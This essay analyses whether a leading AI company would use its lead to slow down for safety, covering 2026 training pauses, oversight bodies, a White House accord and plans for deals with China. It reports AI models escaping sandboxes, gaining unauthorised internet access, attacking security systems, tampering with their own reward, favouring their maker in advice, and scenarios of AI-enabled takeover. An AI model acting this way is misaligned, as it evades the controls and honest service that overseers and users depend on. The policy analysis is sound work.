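Some companies have published triggers, but they also decide when those triggers apply. Some newer promises have no clear trigger. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November to strengthen its safeguards, Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). His statement included a date but no test that outsiders could apply. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). That target comes from its safety roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public aims and not hard commitments.

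By November, Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company, and Altman had promised the same at OpenAI in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of its risk report when a model is "highly capable" and the public version omits important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic must ask them to publish their findings. Outside evaluators and reviewers could reveal that a company had a lead and was not using it, or that a supposed slowdown was false. However, Anthropic's policy does not let the reviewers stop a training run.

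Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can ever align, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The comparison fails for now, but the evaluators could be useful if a later law gave their findings consequences.

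A board could hold a company to its promise if its members could block a risky decision and had no stake in going ahead. Anthropic's trust comes closest to this, but it has no veto over changes to the scaling policy. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation holds 26 per cent of the company, and The Fletcher School published an analysis concluding that the non-profit's board had in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. The analysis treats ownership and control as the same thing, although a small shareholder can have special rights to choose directors. Even a board with full control would have to be willing to use it against the chief executive.

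Existing laws don't require a leading company to use its lead for alignment work. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act drew on company frameworks like Anthropic's. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the new version with their reasons. Anthropic also meets such legal requirements through separate documents, so breaking the promise in its scaling policy might not break the law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and then releasing the result.

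Competition law may be an obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down together could be accused of collusion. Hammond suggests a narrow exemption under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government organise industry for national security. Companies could then share safety practices, pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays.

Amodei's November proposals would go further. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and controls the pace of frontier development. States could add stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Such a law would bind the leading company whether or not it believed in the danger, and would also hold back the American rivals most likely to overtake it.

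## What leaders have done when ahead

The best evidence on whether a leading AI company would slow down is what companies have done voluntarily. The clearest case is from August 2026, when OpenAI became the first company to announce that it had stopped some of its own training for safety reasons.

### OpenAI's slowdown

Two things led to it: the July break-in at Hugging Face and a set of results for Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.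 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the finding triggered OpenAI's promise to slow work on such a model.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

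OpenAI paused only some of its work. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) on its latest models meant for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer, and many Astra experiments had to wait until their computing environments met a new security standard. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research and product work continued too.

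| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models entered three organisations' real systems during tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may be at the critical level and pauses work on it that lacks the new security controls |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a risk report and does not slow development broadly |
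| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause, with its largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it had also paused some training |
| Early September | OpenAI releases Astra |

It is unclear how much time OpenAI lost to the longer hold. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it is also unclear whether the run was under way when the hold began. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. Its new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

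Astra did well on OpenAI's safety tests. In one, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting security systems nearby to see whether the models would attack those instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so these figures don't measure the effect of the pause itself.

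Security problems continued after the pause. In September another internal model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

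### Whether OpenAI was spending a lead

It is doubtful that OpenAI had a lead to use. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) relays an interview in which Altman said the company "fell behind where we wanted to be" on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. However, OpenAI had narrowly led Epoch AI's index in the spring, and Astra turned out to be a large step forward. OpenAI may have been ahead in August, but its announcements did not cite a lead as a reason it could slow down.

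The company gave the break-in and Astra's test results as its reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but later said that the two-week stop followed the break-in and was meant to harden its training systems. Roon, a popular pseudonymous AI commentator quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before a loss of control.

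So OpenAI slowed down in August mainly in response to an incident, and then to comply with a rule it had written for itself. Both led it to delay Astra's release. The slowdown still matters for this strategy because OpenAI held back training as well as a product. The newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, noted that the company had never announced such a slowdown before, and counted it as evidence against the prediction that AI companies would never slow down unless forced.

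That prediction is now wrong as an absolute claim. But even a complete two-week stop would have used only two weeks of whatever lead OpenAI had, and much of its work continued. The plan requires a leader to give up months, probably without a public embarrassment to prompt it.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner thought the pause was a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be. OpenAI's decision to tie the large run to new security requirements fits this description. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs pacing that others can predict and verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

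### Anthropic's response

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said publicly that a pause would be unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Tech Brew (2026) remarked on the reversal of roles, since former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic over safety concerns.

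In *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath suggested several explanations. Anthropic's alignment work could be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models could be too weak to show the same problems yet, or the company could be seeing warning signs it had not discussed.

The last of these was partly right. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents. It had also paused hacking tests by outside organisations and, briefly, its own. By the time of the disclosure, most of the training had resumed under a new monitor that could block an escape attempt in progress. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasted this disclosure with the company's earlier argument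 that it had no immediate need to pause.

Part of the mismatch comes from dates. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, before the company had found the incidents. But Anthropic published it on 14 August, when its pause had probably begun. OpenAI therefore appeared to be slowing down alone in the second half of August, when both companies had stopped some of their riskiest training. If each company's restraint depends on seeing the other's, as in some of the race models, an unannounced pause does little to encourage a rival to hold back.

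Anthropic had also taken a less noticed step earlier, in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a task with an automatic way of scoring the result, and the company had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as rewards that a model could win by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

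In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. This is good evidence that a few weeks of checking can remove one cause of bad behaviour, but Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause.

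In the spring of 2026, Anthropic probably came closer than any company has to giving up some of a lead to work on safety. Many insiders thought it was ahead. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and paused most new product features. No public incident had forced it to. However, it froze changes to its training tasks but did not announce a halt to training. It cited its exposure to attackers and faults in its training tasks as reasons, and did not present any of this as a use of its lead. By July it had another internal model, somewhat more capable than the best one it had released.

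### Holding back a release

Most of the delays that companies point to are delays in releasing a finished model. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious use. It later held GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing, according to mtslive, before releasing it in March 2023. Seven months is longer than the leads companies have today. But OpenAI announced no limit on further training in either case, so its researchers could keep working on the next model during each delay.

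Anthropic's first delay was similar. The company said in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March. Anthropic kept building models, but it gave up its chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous, which is a better sign of sincerity than most promises.

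Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing a system, called Model 2 in its August report, that it had no plans to release but was already using heavily inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. He thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world.

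A company that holds back a release loses revenue and customers, but it can keep or even increase its lead in capability. Rivals can't distil a system they can't use, while the company can use it to help build its successor. An analyst who posts as ChrisGPT told Axios he thought Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it kept developing while the others paced themselves.

Release delays have safety benefits, such as giving defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same tools. But they are weak evidence for the third premise, because a company can refuse to sell its best model and still be racing. The evidence for that premise is essentially the training pauses of 2026, none of which is known to have lasted more than several weeks.

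### Commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they paused. Fortune (2026) described them as racing to list first, because investors might favour whichever company did so. ThePrint reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, filed confidentially for a listing in June, and expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

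Two weeks of that spending comes to about $1.9 billion. The August pause must have wasted far less, since OpenAI's other research and its products kept running. Six months of the same spending would come to $25 billion. A leader that used a six-month lead would switch many of its chips to safety work instead of leaving them idle, but it would still have to explain to investors why so much money had not produced a better product.

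OpenAI was also falling behind its main competitor. By late August Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. A company in second place may feel it can't delay, while the leader has more room to do so but also more to lose. At the $2 trillion valuation that mtslive gave for Anthropic's planned listing, each of its seven founders would own shares worth about $40 billion.

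Nobody knows how shareholders would react to a long pause. Heath found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been a listed company when it announced its August slowdown. The effects might spread beyond one company's investors. By Axios' figures, roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and about a third of American wealth depended on those shares. A government worried about a crash, or about China, would have reason to discourage a pause. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by Axios).

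Commercial pressure can also favour caution. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026), Reed Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, argued that safety is part of the product, because a company that sells unreliable AI won't last long. On this view, OpenAI stopped for the same reason a carmaker recalls a faulty model. The argument is convincing for faults that customers can see, such as agents that hack other companies. It gives a company much less reason to stop for a model that behaves well with customers but might be hiding its aims, which is when extra months of alignment work would matter most.

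Many people doubt the companies' motives. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused them of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and releasing models. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. This lobbying suggests that OpenAI wants to decide for itself whether to slow down, though it doesn't prove that the August pause was insincere.

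### Staff who doubt their companies

Some employees don't expect these companies to slow down enough. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, posted in support of Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios reported that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

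Several senior people left OpenAI's safety and ethics work around the time of its pause, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led its mission alignment work. Axios gave no reasons for their departures, and OpenAI was losing commercial executives in the same months, so it would be wrong to assume they all left in protest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

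If Freedman is right, staff can make it harder for companies to race. The companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, many of whom are worried and could easily find other work. But this influence may fade just when the plan requires it, because resignations would do less harm to a company whose AI systems do most of its research.

### Simulated races

Real leaders have faced this choice only a few times, so researchers have also studied how people behave in role-playing games. In the best-known of these, *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several turns, and facilitators decide the consequences of the teams' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended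 heavily on cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. The paper describes recurring patterns from the facilitators' memory and does not count how often a leading team slowed down.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Players act as company leaders, governments and AI systems, usually starting as AI research is becoming automated. *AI 2027* draws on these games for its sense of how people might act under pressure, but it doesn't report how many leaders slowed down.

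Even a careful count of how often players pause would be hard to use as evidence of what real leaders would do. Players lose nothing of value by pausing, while a real chief executive could lose a job and a fortune, so games may overstate how readily leaders would pause. Players may also worry more about AI than the people who would make the real decision. Facilitators choose how dangerous the technology is and how fast rivals move, and those choices largely determine whether slowing down is a good strategy in the game. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan can fail, such as a theft during a pause, than for estimating how likely a leader is to try it.

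### The American nuclear monopoly

People who worry about an AI race often compare it to the development of the atomic bomb. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, likened it to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The history gives his warning some support. The Americans began their project largely because they feared a German bomb, and they continued it after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

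From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a lead that no AI company can match. Bostrom discussed this period in *Superintelligence* as an example of what a frontrunner might do with its lead. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no great power could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for cheating.

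The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with existing weapons destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. It also expected to be outvoted by the United States and its allies in any agency, and it was already working on its own bomb. The talks failed. The United States kept building and testing weapons during them, so it never slowed down while it was ahead. It offered to give up its monopoly, but only on terms that would have kept it ahead until every other country had submitted to inspection.

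The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb the next month, after spies had passed them details of the American design. An AI company that relied on its own estimate of a rival's progress could make the same mistake, and it would have a lead of months instead of years.

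The comparison is unfair to the AI strategy in one important way, because an AI leader that fears losing control of its own system has a selfish reason to wait that President Truman did not have. Slowing down would not have made American bombs much safer for Americans, since the danger came from other countries having bombs. The history is more relevant to what a leader does about its rivals before they catch up.

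## What has to happen before the lead runs out

A lead ends when a rival builds AI as capable as the system the leader stopped to study. By then the leader may know how to make such a system safe, but the rival may not know how or may not care. Suppose a carelessly built system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the leader's pause lowers the risk from its own system to 10 per cent. If the rival then builds its system carelessly, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from either system is 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). If the rival uses the leader's methods, the chance is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). These illustrative numbers assume that the leader's system can't protect anyone from the rival's.

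Solving alignment is therefore not enough. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers racing to deploy first might not use a solution properly even if they had one. The AI Futures Project's roadmap for Plan C sketches four ways the world could still avoid a misaligned superintelligence: rivals could adopt the leader's alignment methods, the leader could outpace them, laws or agreements could restrain them, or someone could stop them by force. The leader has to use the months it gains to make at least one of these possible.

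### When safe methods cost more

The easiest case is a method that keeps working as AI gets more capable and costs little to use. The leader could publish it, and rivals would probably adopt it, because even a reckless company would rather have AI that obeys it. The method would also have to work on models that rivals had designed and trained differently. If it did, the world would probably have many aligned systems with different owners, who could still misuse their systems or fight one another.

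There may be no such method. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares it to the cost of seat belts and airbags. He thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence while developing it at maximum speed. A rival desperate to catch up has an obvious reason to avoid this tax and, according to the roadmap, would very probably end up with a rogue AI.

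The tax also makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead. Suppose the rival ignores safety and moves at full speed, while safe methods slow the leader down. By the catch-up formula, the leader stays ahead for:

**months ahead = lead left at handoff / fraction of speed lost to safety**

| Lead left at handoff | Safety costs 10% of speed | Safety costs 25% | Safety costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
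| 3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A leader with one month of lead left would stay ahead for between five weeks and two months if it used the kind of safer method that Irving favours, which is two to ten times slower. Greenblatt's hope that one month is enough after handoff therefore depends on safety requiring fairly little extra time, or on very fast AI systems needing only a few weeks to make the leader secure.

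Even if the leader finished first, the rival would still be there, so the leader would need to have systems that could defend everyone against a rogue AI before the rival built one. The roadmap also predicts that rapid growth in software will be followed by rapid growth in physical technology, such as nanotechnology. The leader might then have to choose between care and speed again.

Stopping rivals by force could start a war, could fail, and would leave whoever succeeded with enormous power that nobody could check.

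### Rules that bind rivals

A law can make slower, safer methods practical, because a company loses little by using one if its competitors must do the same. The AI Futures Project expects that a cap on each company's risk would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones only a tenth as efficient.

The group has also proposed simpler rules. The government could order a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could instead require them to use at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. A company that used its safety share for capability research would have to give its competitors the results, so auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. Publication would also give rivals the leader's safety methods. The government could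 also let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group thinks the US government could impose a pacing rule today with almost no preparation, but getting the rule adopted may be slow. The bill on remote access to chips was still in the Senate four months after the House passed it, and most companies' leads would have run out in that time. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about governments in a crisis. He points out that the Trump administration used to oppose all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to deployment of a Claude model because it feared that users could get round the safeguards.

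Another option in the roadmap is for a government to bar everyone except the leader from building advanced AI. The leader then wouldn't have to share its methods or persuade anyone to use them. But a company that asked for such a monopoly would look self-interested even if it was sincere, and an American law wouldn't stop a Chinese developer.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has no such law. It has a voluntary agreement, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

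1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should make sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

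The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

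The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. On 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

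The accord's reported terms change little about what a leader has to do alone. They don't limit how fast a company develops AI, name a capability level at which it must stop, or require it to use a safer method that costs more. A company that paused would have no assurance that the other signatories would do the same. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals may learn nothing from them. The accord includes the American companies that a leader would worry about most, but no Chinese developers.

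The regular meetings could still become useful. If the companies can agree on common standards for monitoring models, they will have a place to discuss shared limits on the speed of development, with the government already involved. But they would need a much stronger agreement before any of them could safely rely on it.

### Plan C, "Burn the Lead"

*AI 2040* includes a short story about what happens when a country slows down without binding its rivals to do the same. In Plan C, the US government can see by 2030 that AI is about to take over AI research completely. It wants a pause for safety work, but the companies and China resist. The United States ends up pausing alone for a few months during the intelligence explosion. It uses the time to work on alignment and on control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Plan C differs from Plan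 B in that the United States doesn't sabotage Chinese projects.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan C is still fundamentally a race with China. To stay able to win, the United States chooses modest safeguards that delay it by no more than a few months. He said these safeguards might only be "nibbling on problems at the edges". In the group's short stories, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance with a deal.

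The AI Futures Project considers Plan C better than a full race but still a bad plan. It thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough time for the safety work. Even if the work succeeded, the group is alarmed by the question of whose orders the resulting superintelligence would follow. It also considers the risk of a third world war too high.

The objection about power applies even if alignment goes perfectly, because an obedient AI does whatever its owner wants. Kokotajlo expects that on the present path, one to three companies could take over most of the world's work while choosing their systems' values in secret. He describes an experiment in which Claude advised people choosing between a better-paid job and one they cared about more. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job when that job was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. The effect was small, but a similar bias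 in millions of conversations about politics could influence an election without anyone noticing. Later, if AI systems ran weapons factories and commanded robot armies, whoever controlled those systems could carry out a coup without needing soldiers to obey.

Carlsmith argues that using a lead to slow down puts less pressure on the world to centralise power. This is true during the slowdown but may not be afterwards. If the leader stays ahead for good, wins a legal monopoly or stops its rivals by force, it ends up with the only superintelligence. Power stays spread out only if rivals adopt the leader's methods or a general rule applies to them all. A leader that wants to avoid concentrating power has to give up some control before it wins. Kokotajlo suggests a legal framework that lets the president stop dangerous AI development, with the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress overseeing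 those decisions.

The risk of war comes from what other countries expect to happen after the pause. Under Plan C, the Chinese government would see that the United States still intended to build superintelligence first. The pause might make an accident less likely, but it wouldn't make China safer from American domination. Kokotajlo also worries about Russia, whose leaders might fear that American AI would find a way to neutralise their nuclear weapons "any month now".

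Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a leader that pauses just short of superintelligence gives its rivals extra months to sabotage it. The pause might calm rivals only if they can see and inspect it, and Plan C has no inspections.

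### A deal with China instead

Under Plan A, the group's preferred plan, both countries would slow down and check on each other, which is meant to address all three objections. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how this would work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply. Customer records and the size of modern data centres would help inspectors find existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. Those chips would go to data centres that both sides can inspect, and the two countries would raise a shared limit on capability step by step.

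The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent, it would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish in about ten years. Another is that treaties break down. Alexander notes that nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia lasted decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

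| | Plan C | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | A few months | About ten years |
| What it needs from China | Nothing | A deal with inspections on both sides |
| Who has the most capable AI | Probably one company or government | Companies in several countries |
| If it fails | Rivals catch up before the safety work is done | Both sides may race again with far more chips |

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if the world carries out Plan A.

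Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants people to take it seriously but doesn't endorse it, lists the objections that the United States would never agree to it and that China would never agree to it. One critic he quotes, Kyle Corbitt, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Others regard government control of computing power as a step towards dictatorship. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders now think time is on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He expects them to become interested in a deal if they realise they won't catch up, but by then the United States may think it is winning and see no need for one.

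Forethought's worry about accumulated chips is the best argument that a deal could be more dangerous than a pause by one country. If Plan A broke down after several years, the two countries could race with far more computing power than they had at the start, whereas a pause of a few months would add very little. A failed deal would therefore be more dangerous than a failed pause, but a pause is more likely to fail, because under Plan C rivals will catch up within months unless something stops them.

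Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that Plan A relies on AI to help solve alignment. He expects people working with AI to settle on wrong answers, although he thinks the attempt might produce enough evidence to convince world leaders to shut development down. MIRI prefers the international halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Soares' objection is even stronger against Plan C, which depends on the same help from AI and leaves far less time to notice a mistake.

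Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A, thinks it puts too much emphasis on the race with China. Kokotajlo now partly agrees. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then seek a deal with China if China races ahead. He tentatively suggests starting by requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to slow down too, because so much of its progress comes from American work.

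This approach starts as a mild version of Plan C and could turn into Plan A. It avoids having to choose between them in advance, which seems sensible when nobody knows whether China would agree. But if Kokotajlo is wrong about how much China depends on American progress, the United States will have used up part of its lead before negotiations begin.

### Using a pause to win an agreement

Even if a few months isn't long enough to finish the safety work, a pause of that length might help bring about a longer slowdown. It can act as a costly signal, an action that someone insincere would be unlikely to take. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that American leaders are sincerely worried about AI. It expects sincere leaders to pause 60 per cent of the time and insincere ones only 5 per cent of the time, because of what they would give up by pausing. After seeing a pause, China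 should be about 84 per cent confident that the Americans are sincere. But if insincere leaders could easily fake a pause, and would do so half the time, its confidence should rise only to about 34 per cent. A leader that wants its pause to persuade a rival therefore has to let the rival verify that the pause is real.

A leader can also use the time to show governments what its systems might do. Kokotajlo thinks more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could lead China to take loss of control seriously. A paused company would have its most capable model and plenty of staff available for controlled demonstrations, which would be much safer than waiting for another accident. But showing that a system is dangerous also shows that it is powerful, and a government might respond by trying harder to build one.

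Warnings don't always lead to strong action. The White House accord was voluntary, even though Basu described it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In about 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project, players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

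Verification is the most practical thing to work on during a pause. The roadmap suggests using AI to design better monitoring hardware, search for secret projects and inspect data centres without revealing trade secrets. An AI inspector could examine everything a company was doing and report only whether it was complying. The AI Futures Project thinks the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add no more than about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

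The equipment would take one to two years to develop, according to Alexander, but the United States would have perhaps six months to a year before China caught up. AI might speed up the design work, but people would still have to manufacture the equipment, install it and persuade the other side to trust it. A country would probably run out of time if it waited until its pause to begin, so it has to do much of this work while it is still developing AI at full speed.

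Both governments also need to know where their own chips are. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted, because China couldn't account for the smuggled chips and the United States would suspect a secret project. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic wants to tighten them, but it agrees with him that poorly enforced controls are harmful.

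Some diplomatic groundwork exists. In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed possibly working together on AI "guardrails" (Salvador (2026), in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*). The think tank IFP recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would use up almost none of the American lead, and it would give a future leader in AI something to offer China when that leader paused.

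### Giving up the lead

A company that can't achieve any of this before its rivals catch up might do more good by dropping out of the race. Clymer recommends this for a company about to fall decisively behind and calls it "self-destruction". The AI Futures Project's roadmap describes a similar option, "self immolation", in which even a leading company stops scaling and lets others overtake it. The company can then put all its resources into safety research, pass the results on to whichever company builds the more capable systems, and show governments how worried it is.

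The obvious objection is that a less careful company then takes the lead. How much this matters depends on how much safer the departing company really was. Suppose that dropping out might shock governments or competitors into an agreement, and that staying in the race would not. Dropping out then lowers the overall risk if the chance of an agreement is greater than:

**(rival's risk − own risk) / (rival's risk − risk under an agreement)**

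If the company's own system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 50 per cent chance, and an agreement would lower the risk to 10 per cent, then dropping out avoids raising the risk only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of producing an agreement. That is a lot to expect from one company's departure. But if its own system's risk is 45 per cent, a 12.5 per cent chance is enough.

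Safety research can also lower the threshold. In the first case, if the company's published work reduces its rival's risk from 50 to 40 per cent, the chance the company needs falls from a half to a third. The rival might ignore that work, especially if the safe methods are slow. The roadmap takes this possibility seriously but warns companies to be careful with the argument, because it conveniently justifies staying in the race.

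A company should use up its lead on safety work if the lead is long, it has a good chance of finishing the work, and its system is much safer than its rivals'. Dropping out of the race looks better for a company that is only weeks ahead and whose system is not much safer than the next company's. Companies will have trouble judging which position they are in, because most think they are more careful than their competitors.

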